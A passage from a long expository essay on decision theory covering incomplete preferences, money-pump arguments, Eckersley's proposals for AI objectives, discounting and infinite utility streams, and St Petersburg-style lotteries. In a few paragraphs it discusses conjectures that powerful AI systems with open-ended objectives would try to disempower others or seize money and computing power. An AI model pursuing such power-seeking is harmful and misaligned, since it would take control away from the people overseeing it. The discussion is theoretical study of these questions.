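She prefers the quiet future with the extra week to the one without it, because both numbers are higher. She can't rank either of them against the restless future, because the first function scores the quiet futures higher and the second scores the restless one higher. The same rule applies to gambles. A 90 percent chance of the improved quiet future and a 10 percent chance of the restless one averages 10.2 on the first function and 5.4 on the second, so she prefers this gamble to the original quiet future. If the chance of the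 restless future rises above one in eight, the first average falls below 10 and she no longer has a preference between the two.

Adding the two functions gives a single function of Aumann's kind, with values of 14 for the original quiet future, 16 for the improved one and 12 for the restless one. Counting discovery three times in the sum gives 22, 26 and 30. Both sums correctly rank the improved quiet future above the original, but tripling the weight on discovery moves the restless future from last to first.

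Dubra and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented by such a set of functions if and only if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity. The set of futures can be finite, or infinite if it meets a technical condition called compactness. A range of legacies from $0 to $1 million is compact, but a range with no upper limit is not. The set of functions is less tightly fixed than a single utility function would be, because adding to the set any weighted sum of its members with no negative weights leaves the preferences unchanged.

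### Gambles between unranked futures

Suppose a coin toss has put the quiet future behind one of two doors and the restless future behind the other. The left door offers the same chance of each civilisation as the right, plus an extra healthy week for everyone. But if the woman could see behind both doors, she would have no preference, whichever way the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she is rationally required to prefer the left door. A set of utility functions gives the same answer, because the extra week raises both averages.

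Tarsney and colleagues use a harder case to argue that completeness holds when outcomes are ranked by how good they are. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the second, heads makes them both artists, with slightly better lives than the artist has in the first lottery, and tails makes them both bankers. Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, and the artist's life is better in the second, so the second seems better for both of them. But if the careers are incomparable, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, and it seems odd that a lottery could be better without having a better outcome.

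Anyone who believes in incomparable lives must either accept this oddity or deny that what is better for each person is better overall. Tarsney and colleagues think it more natural to accept the oddity, which already arises when preferences are represented by a set of utility functions. Suppose one function assigns 10 to the artist's life, 11 to the improved version and 3 to the banker's, while the other assigns them 4, 5 and 9. If the values of the two people's lives are added up, the first lottery is worth 13 on both functions and the second is worth 14. Lederman shows more generally that if preferences have enough gaps, the independence axiom is incompatible with the principle that a preferred lottery must have some preferred outcome. He develops a theory that keeps the principle and gives up independence. Accepting the oddity seems the smaller sacrifice for someone torn between two values,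 because each value alone favours the second lottery.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

A money-pump argument tries to show that certain preferences are irrational because they can lead a person to pay for something they could have kept for free. Chang suggested a simple one against preferential gaps in 1997. Suppose Patricia has a place at an art school. Someone offers her a job at a bank in exchange, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer the place to the job. They then offer to return the place if she gives up the job and pays $100. She doesn't prefer the job to having the place and $100 less either, so she may accept again, in which case she has paid $100 for the place she had at the start.

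But her preferences don't require her to accept either offer, and Gustafsson concedes that the scheme is a poor swindle because she might keep the job. To build a pump that works every time, he uses a principle of precaution. Under this principle, a person should not take a step if the later choices she could make without being irrational might leave her worse off than the alternative and could not leave her better off. Following it protects Patricia from the simple pump, because accepting the job might lead to the place minus $100 and can't lead to anything she prefers to the place. Gustafsson then designs a series of four offers in which following the principle costs her money, even though she knows all four in advance.

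| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the place and pays $100 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She keeps the place and pays $200 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps the place for the job | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | She swaps the place for the job and pays $100 | She keeps the place |

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she has no preference between the place and the job minus $100, so she might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the job minus $100, which is worse than the job, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the job. Precaution requires her to accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then in effect a choice between the place minus $200 and the job, and she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her $200, and could not get her anything she prefers to the place minus $100. So she pays the $100, although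 refusing all four offers would have cost nothing.

Gustafsson defends precaution by returning to the simple pump. He argues that accepting both swaps is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. The second isn't, because by then the free place is gone and she has no preference between the options that remain, so the first must be. Whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what she does later, so accepting the first swap is irrational even if she then keeps the job.

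### Remembering what one has refused

Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that Patricia can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she refuses the free job at offer 3, the policy rules out paying $100 for the same job at offer 4, so she keeps the place. If she refuses to pay $100 at offer 1, the policy rules out paying $200 at offer 2. Whatever else she does, she ends up with either the place or the job, and with all her money.

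Thornley also proves that the policy never makes a person act against a preference, if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming and they can reason backwards. Suppose a woman has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because she prefers A to B. It could make her act against a preference only if she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer A to C. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, and taken A.

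Gustafsson's book contains a reply to plans of this kind. When Patricia reaches offer 4, the free job is no longer available. She had a reason to avoid paying for the job only while she could have it for nothing, so accepting the offer now would not be irrational. What she turned down earlier is a sunk cost. Gustafsson holds that the argument for precaution applies even if Patricia is certain what she would choose later. This is hard to accept, because it means she should pay $100 to guard against a choice she knows she won't make.

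Thornley is answering some writers on AI safety who argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because they would otherwise lose things they value. That is a claim about behaviour, so to resist it, it is enough that a system could follow the policy without such losses, whether or not reason requires it to. Gustafsson assumes completeness in his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, so the dispute affects those axioms too.

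The pump also works only if "the place minus $100" is the same outcome whatever Patricia has refused before. But a complete future includes past offers, and she may dislike a future in which she paid and gained nothing. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been exploited. This reply requires a restriction like Broome's, which has the same drawback for a ranking of complete futures.

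Another reply is that someone who follows Thornley's policy behaves as if their preferences were complete. Once Patricia has swapped the place for the job, she refuses to return to the place minus $100, as if she had preferred the job all along. But if she had started with the job and swapped it for the place, she would refuse to return to the job minus $100. Her earlier choices limit her later ones, but she still cannot rank the job against the place.

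A person can also lose by being too reluctant to trade. *Why Not Subagents?* models incomplete preferences as two people who share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one. Suppose they are equally likely to be offered pepperoni, which would raise the first person's utility by 7 and lower the second's by 2, or olives, which would lower the first's by 2 and raise the second's by 7. The second person would veto pepperoni and the first would veto olives. If they agreed beforehand to accept whichever offer came, each would gain 2.5 on average.

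A single person with both utility functions can get the same gain by comparing plans instead of trades. She doesn't need a fixed rate of exchange between the two utilities, which would make her ranking complete. The plan to accept either offer has a higher average on both functions, so she prefers it even though her ranking of lotteries is incomplete. When the pepperoni arrives, she has no preference against accepting it.

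### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have gaps of this kind by design, rather than a complete ranking. His main evidence is a family of puzzles about populations. One such puzzle compares three futures. In the first, a large population lives very well. The second adds many people whose lives are barely worth living. The third has the same people as the second, and all their lives are barely worth living, but the worst-off are slightly better off than in the second and total well-being is higher. Many people judge the first better than the third, the third better than the second, and the second better than the first. No complete and transitive ranking fits all three judgements.

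One of Eckersley's alternatives is a partial order, in which the system may find two futures incomparable. He proves that the system must suspend at least two of the three comparisons to resolve a puzzle like this. If it suspended only the comparison between the first and third futures, it would still rank the third above the second and the second above the first, so by transitivity it would have to rank the third above the first.

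The other option is to spread probability over complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities is one-third or more. A system can reach that limit by giving a probability of one-third to each of three rankings, where each ranking violates only one judgement and no two violate the same one. With a cycle of n + 1 judgements, the limit is 1/(n + 1).

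A system with a partial order also needs a rule for choosing when the order doesn't identify a best action. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, choosing at random, looking harder for a clearly better action and asking a person, and grants that none is ideal. A system that estimates how likely each action is to be best could take the most likely one if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and ask for supervision otherwise. Asking works well when the person has a preference that the system has not learned. It helps less with the woman who watched the two films, because she has no preference to report. Eckersley notes that existing systems tend to treat an answer like hers as a lack of information or as a sign that the options are about equally good, but it means neither.

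Eckersley also conjectured that powerful systems will almost always try to disempower others if their objectives are open-ended and certain, and that powerful systems with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proved neither conjecture, and the second is doubtful. Money and computing power are useful for both contentment and discovery, so a system uncertain how to weigh those two goals could still rank a future in which it had seized these resources above one in which it had not.

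## Futures that never end

A woman compares two futures in which humanity never dies out. Every year is worth 1 to her in the first and 2 in the second. She prefers the second, but adding up the yearly values doesn't explain why, because both totals are infinite. The totals would still be infinite if the first century of either future were a disaster.

Economists call a list like hers, with one number for each year or generation, a utility stream. A stream omits the promises and other links between years that a complete future includes, but it still raises most of the difficulties. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out that the problem affects anyone who is not absolutely certain that the future is finite.

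### Discounting

Economists usually handle this by giving later years less weight. At a discount rate of 5 percent, each year of delay divides a benefit's value by 1.05. The stream of 1s then adds up to 21 and the stream of 2s to 42, so the second is better. But a benefit in 100 years is worth about 0.8 percent as much as the same benefit now, and a benefit in 500 years about one part in 39 billion. At that rate, saving one life today outweighs saving 38 billion lives in five centuries.

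This kind of discounting is pure time preference, which gives less weight to later years even if people are certain to live through them. It is separate from the chance that nobody will be alive by then. A lottery over complete futures already includes that chance, so discounting for it would count it twice.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that impatience follows, at least for broad classes of streams, from axioms that do not mention it. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a later version, from 1972. It covers complete and transitive rankings of consumption streams that stay between some upper and lower limit, and it has five axioms:

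- A small enough change, even one made to every period at once, never reverses a strict preference (continuity).
- In at least one case, a change to the first period alone makes a stream better (sensitivity).
- The person's ranking of what happens in the first period, in the first two periods, or in all periods after the first does not depend on what the other periods contain (independence).
- If two streams have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else forward does not change their order (stationarity).
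- A stream that is at least as high as another in every period is at least as good (monotonicity).

Any ranking that satisfies these axioms gives a stream x₁, x₂, x₃, … the value

V = u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …,

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

To see why α must be below 1, suppose every period contains the same consumption c. The value of a stream equals u(x₁) plus α times the value of the rest, and here the rest is identical to the whole, so V = u(c) + αV. If α were 1, u(c) would have to be 0 for every c, and no level of consumption would be better than any other. If α were above 1, V would equal −u(c)/(α − 1), so permanently higher consumption would make the stream worse.

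The axioms are more restrictive than they look. Independence rules out preferring a life that improves over one that declines, and according to Lauwers it should be seen as a simplification rather than a realistic assumption. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, note another consequence that Koopmans did not foresee. Because he ranked every stream, his axioms imply a limit on how good a single period can be. Without this limit, some streams would improve faster than discounting shrinks them, and their totals would again be infinite.

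Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this limit by ranking fewer streams. They require that if a stream is better than consuming at some fixed level forever, it stays better when that level replaces everything after a sufficiently distant date. The recovering alcoholic who cares only about never drinking again breaks this rule. He prefers never drinking to always drinking, but he would consider a million sober years followed by endless drinking no better than always drinking.

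The axioms also don't determine the discount rate, and small differences in the rate have large effects. Lauwers reproduces a calculation of how much a dollar must return for investing it to be worth more than spending it now. After 200 years, it must return about $16 at a rate of 1.4 percent and $206 at 2.7 percent. After 1,000 years, the figures are about $1.1 million and $372 billion.

Lauwers also gives an example about a forest, counted here in years. People can log the forest lightly and get 0.25 a year forever. Or they can hold back for 16 years, getting 0.1 a year, then cut at full capacity for 16 years, getting 1 a year, which destroys the forest and leaves nothing from then on. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the discounted total is 5.25 for light logging and about 6.35 for destroying the forest. Without discounting, the total from light logging is higher after 71 years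 and stays higher forever.

Koopmans ethically preferred to treat generations equally, but gave this up because it conflicted with his axioms. He called the lower consumption of distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." The economist Kenneth Arrow defended discounting on moral grounds, arguing that if one generation's investment could benefit every later one, equal treatment would require that generation to give up almost everything. Lauwers replies that this assumes later generations will be at least as well off, and that if growth gives way to decline, discounting leaves less for people who are already poorer.

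### Treating all times alike

The opposite view is that the date of a benefit doesn't matter. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Economists usually express this view for endless streams as finite anonymity, which requires that rearranging finitely many periods leaves a stream exactly as good as before.

Consider the streams

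A = 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and B = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

Swapping the first two years of A gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which must be as good as A. But turning A into B takes infinitely many swaps, so finite anonymity does not settle how A compares with B.

The strong Pareto condition requires that a stream gets better if at least one year improves and none gets worse. It ranks 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … above A, but it can't compare A with B either, because each is better in half the years.

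Lauwers shows that strong Pareto and stationarity conflict with a rule that counts A and B as equally good because they differ only by a swap within each pair of years. By finite anonymity, A is as good as 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so under this rule B is too. Deleting the 0 that begins both B and this stream turns B into A and the other stream into 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so by stationarity A is as good as 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. But 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is B with a better first year, so by strong Pareto it is better than B, and therefore better than A.

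Even without the extra rule, equal treatment conflicts with other conditions on a ranking. In 1965, Peter Diamond published a proof, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, that no complete and transitive ranking of streams with values from 0 to 1 satisfies all three of finite anonymity, strong Pareto and Koopmans's continuity axiom.

Comparing streams by their running totals conflicts with continuity. If the first year falls from 1 to 0 and nothing else changes, the stream gets worse. If every later year also rises by 0.001, the gains make up for the loss after a thousand years and keep growing, so the stream is better than the original. The same would happen with a yearly gain of a billionth. A change too small to notice in any single year therefore reverses the preference, which continuity forbids. This case also troubled Arrow, because the first generation gives up everything so that each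 later one can have slightly more.

One reason to drop continuity is that it depends on a choice of which streams count as close to each other. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that even without continuity, no way of assigning a real number to each stream satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. This holds even if every year is worth either 0 or 1.

The reason resembles the problem of the man who cared first about a forest's survival and only then about his children's legacy. All the fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a numbered list. For each number r between 0 and 1, let the stream x(r) have a 1 in year n if the nth fraction is below r, and a 0 otherwise. Let x⁺(r) be the same stream with a single 0 changed to 1. Strong Pareto requires x⁺(r) to be assigned a higher number than x(r), so there is a gap between the two numbers.

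If s is larger than r, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so x(s) has infinitely many 1s where x(r) has 0s. We can move the extra 1 in x⁺(r) to one of those places, by swapping two years if necessary, so x(s) has a higher number than x⁺(r). The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. Each gap would then have to contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more values of r than fractions.

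### A ranking nobody can write down

A person can have a ranking without a utility function, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive rankings satisfy both conditions. He started with the comparisons that the conditions require. One stream is better than another if some rearrangement of finitely many of its years makes it at least as good in every year and better in at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B. We can rank such a pair either way, add whatever follows by transitivity, and move on to the next.

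There are too many pairs to put in a list and go through one by one. Svensson's proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that infinitely many arbitrary choices have been made without giving a rule for making them.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that this reliance is unavoidable. The argument is short for streams of 0s and 1s. Suppose two streams are each generated by tossing a fair coin forever, and there is a definite probability that the first is better. Rearranging finitely many tosses does not affect which stream is better, and a classical theorem implies that an event unaffected by such rearrangements has probability 0 or 1. The second stream is as likely to be better as the first. The two probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and the streams are almost certainly equally good.

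It follows that, for some stream Z, a randomly generated stream is almost certainly just as good as Z. Flipping the first toss of a random stream gives another random stream, which must also almost certainly be just as good as Z. But the original and flipped streams are identical except that one has a better first year, so they can't both be just as good as Z. The set of pairs in which the first stream is better therefore can't be assigned a probability, contrary to our assumption.

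Zame concludes that the usual axioms of mathematics, with only a weak form of the axiom of choice, can neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, no ranking defined by a formula can be proved to satisfy both conditions. Zame also claimed that any ranking that treats generations equally leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict preference. Greinecker and Nielsen refuted this claim in a 2025 correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, giving as a counterexample a complete ranking with a strict preference between almost all pairs. Zame's other theorems stand because they use the faulty step in the proof of that claim only where it is valid.

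Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by another route, assuming only that a stream gets better when infinitely many years improve and none gets worse. Any infinite set of dates cuts the future into blocks. One stream can have 1s in the odd-numbered blocks and 0s elsewhere, and a second can have 1s in the even-numbered blocks and 0s elsewhere. Lauwers collects all the sets of dates for which the second stream is better. Whether or not an infinite set of dates is in this collection, removing some of its dates can leave an infinite set for which the opposite is true. Mathematicians call a collection with this property non-Ramsey, and they cannot prove that one exists without a strong form of the axiom of choice. According to *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020), a complete ranking requires an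 even stronger form of that axiom than a non-Ramsey collection does.

These theorems are about ranking all streams. If we consider only streams that a computer program can produce, we can number the programs and go through the pairs of streams in order. Whenever earlier decisions don't settle a pair, we can put the stream whose program comes first on top. This gives an explicit and complete ranking that satisfies both conditions, but whether A ranks above B depends on how the programs are numbered, which has nothing to do with what anyone cares about. A machine could follow this ranking, but there would be no reason to attribute it to a person.

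The alternative is to weaken strong Pareto. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require a ranking to place one stream above another only when no year is worse and all but finitely many years are better. They prove that ordinary numbers can represent a ranking that satisfies this condition and finite anonymity if and only if the possible values of a year contain no subset ordered like the positive and negative whole numbers. Any finite set of values passes this test. The full range from 0 to 1 fails it, because it contains the sequence …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, which has no first or last member. When the test fails, rankings that satisfy both conditions still exist, but none is explicit.

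When the values do pass, Dubey and Laguzzi construct a suitable ranking by counting how often the worst value occurs. Fewer occurrences are better, and the next-worst value breaks ties. But two streams count as equally good if the worst value occurs infinitely often in both. A and B therefore tie with each other and with a stream that has ninety-nine 0s for every 1. Few people who care about the future would consider that last stream as good as the other two.

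### Overtaking

An explicit rule can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto if it leaves some pairs of streams unranked. One such rule is the overtaking criterion, which ranks stream x above stream y if, from some date on, the running total of x stays above that of y. It ranks the stream of 2s above the stream of 1s, since the total is higher from the first year on, and the lightly logged forest above the destroyed one, since the total is higher from year 71 on. Improving a single year also makes a stream better, because it raises the total from that year on.

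The running totals of A are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … and those of B are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. A is ahead after every odd year and level after every even one, so it never stays ahead and the criterion doesn't rank the pair. A more lenient version requires only that A never fall behind, so it ranks A above B. Lauwers regards this preference as a form of impatience, since A's only advantage is that its good years come first.

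Even the lenient version cannot rank

C = 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and D = 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ….

C is ahead by 1 after every odd year and behind by 1 after every even year. If coin tosses decide every year of two streams, the lead will also almost certainly switch between them infinitely often.

*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no assignment of real numbers to streams preserves the overtaking criterion's preferences. The criterion is still useful in practice. Bowling and colleagues use a similar rule to compare reinforcement learning policies that run forever. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length on, the person finds its distribution over histories of that length at least as good as the other's. Their discounts can vary from step to step and can equal 1, so they cannot rely on discounting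 to keep total reward finite.

### Adding up to an infinite number

Overtaking ranks futures without measuring how much better one is than another, so we can't use it to weigh a half chance of one endless future against the certainty of another. Ord proposes giving each stream an infinite total. The streams of 1s and 2s looked equal because ordinary arithmetic has only one positive infinity, so Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, a larger system that includes many infinite numbers of different sizes.

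Each hyperreal number corresponds to an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω (omega), and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. To add up an endless stream, Ord takes the sequence of its running totals and treats that sequence as a number, which amounts to adding up the first ω terms:

- 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 1, 2, 3, …, so it equals ω.
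- 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the running totals 2, 4, 6, …, so it equals 2ω.
- 0 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 0, 1, 2, …, so it equals ω − 1.

The third sum reflects the loss of a single good year, which ordinary infinity could not. We can also average the totals. A coin toss between the stream of 2s and a stream of 0s is worth ½ × 2ω + ½ × 0 = ω, the same as getting the stream of 1s for certain.

Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that is missing only finitely many positions is large. For every set of positions, exactly one of the set and its complement is large. Any set that contains a large set is also large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. A collection of large sets that follows these rules is called a free ultrafilter. There are many free ultrafilters, but nobody can specify one explicitly, because their existence depends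 on the axiom of choice.

The sums of A and B differ by the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …. If the set of odd positions is large, this sequence equals 1, so A is worth (ω + 1)/2 and B is worth (ω − 1)/2. If the set of even positions is large, it equals 0 and both streams are worth ω/2. The sums of C and D differ by 1, −1, 1, −1, …, so the ultrafilter determines which stream is better, with C better if the set of odd positions is large and D better if the set of even positions is.

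Picking one ultrafilter would give a complete ranking, but the choice would be arbitrary and nobody could write it down. Ord prefers to call one stream definitely better only if its total is higher on every ultrafilter. He acknowledges that this gives the same order as the overtaking criterion, so the advantage of his method is that it also measures how much better one stream is than another. He also suggests averaging over all ultrafilters. If half of them contained the set of odd positions, A would beat B by ½ and C would tie with D. But he has not found a satisfactory way to define the average.

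Ord's method gives up some kinds of impartiality. Putting a year worth 0 in front of the stream 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, 3, … and lowers the total by ω, even though the original years are only delayed. Making every year of the original stream worse by 1 gives the same new stream, so even a weak Pareto condition requires it to be worse. A complete future distinguishes these two cases, which have identical numbers, by specifying whether the same people live a year later or different people live worse lives.

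Ord argues that because such methods exist, it is premature to discount the future just to keep totals finite. This seems right, but it does not answer Koopmans. Ord's totals satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto, so they conflict with continuity, as in the case where a tiny permanent gain outweighs the first generation's entire welfare. Someone who finds that sacrifice unacceptable still has a reason to discount.

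### Universes without a centre

Years come in an order that determines the running totals, but places have no such order. Some mainstream theories in cosmology suggest that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets, in which case the values at even a single moment may have no finite total.

Ord proposes drawing a sphere around some point, letting it grow so that it eventually reaches every place, and using the total inside it as the running total. The result can depend on the starting point, and physics does not single one out. Relativity complicates the method further.

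Suppose inhabited planets lie in an endless row, numbered in both directions from planet 0. A change would make every positively numbered planet better by 1 and every negatively numbered planet worse by 1. Someone who adds up the effects outwards from planet 0 finds that the gains and losses cancel. Someone who starts from planet 5 has counted ten gains and no losses after five steps outwards. Each further step adds one gain and one loss, so the total stays at 10. Someone who starts from planet −5 gets −10. The three people reach different totals even though they all count every planet equally.

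Dependence on a starting point is a serious problem for someone who wants an ethical verdict that holds whatever the starting point, but it matters less for a person's own ranking. A fully described future already identifies the person doing the ranking, so that person's location is a natural place to start adding. Two neighbours may then rank the same universes differently, but people's preferences often differ.

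We could avoid starting points by adding up people instead of places, but an infinite population can be rearranged. Suppose that in one universe, 99 of every 100 people on each planet are happy and one is miserable, while in a second universe the proportions are reversed. Both universes contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, so we could turn the second into the first by moving people between planets, without making anyone's life better or worse. Someone who cares only about how each person fares would see no improvement, although almost every place would look far better. On Ord's method, the first universe is better by an infinite amount.

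Judging a future by its places can even give the opposite result from judging it by its people. In 1995, the philosopher James Cain described a sphere of suffering that expands through an infinite universe of happy immortals. At any moment, the sphere contains only finitely many people and infinitely many are still happy outside it, so the universe is always overwhelmingly happy when judged moment by moment. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone, and each person it reaches suffers forever, so every person has a finite stretch of happiness followed by endless misery.

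Amanda Askell's doctoral thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), defends the Pareto condition for people and accepts that many infinite universes are then incomparable. A simplified version of the argument uses two universes, P and Q, with the same inhabitants, each of whom is either happy or miserable. Infinitely many people are happy only in P, and infinitely many others only in Q.

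Suppose P is at least as good as Q. Pair each person who is happy only in P with someone who is happy only in Q, leaving at least one member of the second group unpaired. Let the members of each pair exchange lives in Q, and call the result Q′. Everyone who is happy in P is also happy in Q′, and so is each unpaired member of the second group, who is miserable in P. By the Pareto condition, Q′ is better than P, and therefore better than Q.

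But Q and Q′ have the same pattern of happiness and misery, and the exchange that turned Q into Q′ also turns Q′ back into Q. If it doesn't matter who lives which life, the exchange cannot be an improvement in only one direction. So P is not at least as good as Q. By the same argument with P and Q swapped, Q is not at least as good as P, so the two are incomparable.

Hayden Wilkinson makes the opposite choice in *Infinite Aggregation* (2021). He argues that the person-based condition leaves too many realistic cases incomparable, and he gives priority to improvements in every region of space and time. This allows many more comparisons, but it means a universe can be better even if it is worse for everyone in it.

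A person whose ranking covers infinite universes can avoid the contradiction by caring who lives which life, as most people do about their own families. They could also accept gaps in the ranking or give up the Pareto condition for people. They need none of these changes to compare options that affect only finitely many lives, each by a finite amount, because the rest of the universe is the same under every option and they can just add up the differences.

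## Lotteries with no upper limit on value

Suppose humanity is certain to die out but could last any number of years first. Every possible future then has a finite total value, so the problems of endless futures don't arise. But no future is best, because another good year would always improve it. The lack of a best future is enough to cause problems when the futures are prizes in a lottery.

### The St Petersburg lottery

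Nicolaus Bernoulli discovered the standard example, and Daniel Bernoulli published it in St Petersburg in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so the player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each possible result adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible results, so the expected value is infinite. A gambler who maximises expected money should therefore pay any finite sum to play, although the prize is $4 or less three times in four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes Ian Hacking's guess that few people would pay even $25.

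Daniel Bernoulli's answer was to average utility instead of money. If 2ⁿ dollars has a utility of n, the ticket's expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, which makes it as good as $4. But if the prizes are raised to $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, with the same probabilities, their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite. Such a lottery exists for any utility function that has no upper limit.

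The prizes could also be futures, with humanity lasting 2ⁿ good centuries if the first heads comes on toss n. Someone who values every good century equally would prefer this lottery to a guarantee of a billion good centuries, even though it has a 75 percent chance of giving humanity at most four.

### Sums that depend on their order

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, described a worse case, the Pasadena game. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

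1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …,

which adds up to about 0.69. But we could take two gains for every loss:

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + ….

Every term still appears exactly once, but the total is now about 1.04, according to a calculation in UBC's *Math 101*. Bernhard Riemann proved that terms like these can be ordered to give any total, as Riddle explains in *Rearranging the Alternating Harmonic Series*. To reach 5, for instance, we add gains until the total passes 5, subtract one loss, add gains until it passes 5 again, and so on. Because the total depends on the order of the terms, the game has no expected value.

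Baker replies in *Putting Expectations in Order* that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order. The tosses do come in an order, but a lottery over futures gives each future a probability without arranging the futures in a sequence. A single spin of a wheel with infinitely many slices, each half as wide as the last, would offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities.

Kenny Easwaran found another reason to favour 0.69. Someone who plays the game a very large number of times will probably win close to that amount per game on average. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified game to argue that such an average can be a very poor guide to the value of playing once. This objection seems decisive for complete futures, because only one of them will happen.

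The usual axioms don't determine the values of such games either. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that they allow any finite values. They even allow a person to value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game, which pays a dollar more whatever happens.

### Two identical tickets

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the problem in these examples lies in the preferences themselves, so a better way to add infinitely many numbers would not be enough. (This Russell is the philosopher Jeffrey Russell, not Stuart Russell.) Their character Lin values every extra dollar equally. She values a St Petersburg ticket at more than $n, for every n, because it is better than a ticket that pays nothing after the first n tosses, which has an expected value of $n. But any certain outcome she values above every finite sum is better than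 the ticket, because the ticket is sure to pay a finite sum. So nothing she could have for certain is exactly as good as the ticket. Ord's hyperreal method gives the ticket a value, ω, but it gives the same value to an endless stream of 1s, which is better than any prize the ticket can pay.

Suppose Lin holds ticket A and a stranger holds ticket B, which pays out on a separate series of tosses. If she learns that A has won $16, or any other amount, she would rather have B. But if she instead learns what B has won, she would rather have A. If her preferences now should match the ones she is certain to have after learning a result, she should prefer B to A and also A to B.

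These preferences can cost Lin money. The stranger offers B and $100 in exchange for A, and she spends $50 on the trip to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that B has won $16. She values A above $116, so she goes home with A, having spent $50 for nothing. She would have done the same whatever B had won. In another version, Lin foresees that hearing A's result would make her accept a bad swap, and pays $50 to avoid hearing it.

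Their argument relies on these axioms:

- Lin's preferences are complete and transitive.
- Suppose two mixtures give the same probabilities to their parts, and there may be infinitely many parts. If every part of one mixture is at least as good as the matching part of the other, the whole mixture is at least as good. If some part with a positive probability is also better, the whole mixture is better (countable independence).

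For any prize, some ticket that stops paying after enough tosses is at least as good as the prize, and the full ticket is better than that ticket. By transitivity, the full ticket is therefore better than each of its prizes. The story on the doorstep also requires completeness. If Lin did not prefer B and $50 to A, completeness would imply that she found A at least as good as B and $50, and the same story would work with the tickets swapped.

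The ticket is a mixture of its prizes. It is also a mixture, with the same probabilities, of copies of itself, since it makes no difference which copy Lin receives. Each copy is better than the matching prize, so countable independence implies that the ticket is better than itself, which is a contradiction.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom implies this principle only for mixtures with finitely many parts. Someone could accept their axiom and reject the infinite version, but Russell and Isaacs think the main arguments for the axiom also support the infinite version. For example, if it is irrational to pay to avoid free information, it should not matter whether the information answers a question with ten possible answers or infinitely many. People who already reject independence, as Buchak does, can reject the infinite version too.

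### A contradiction from weaker assumptions

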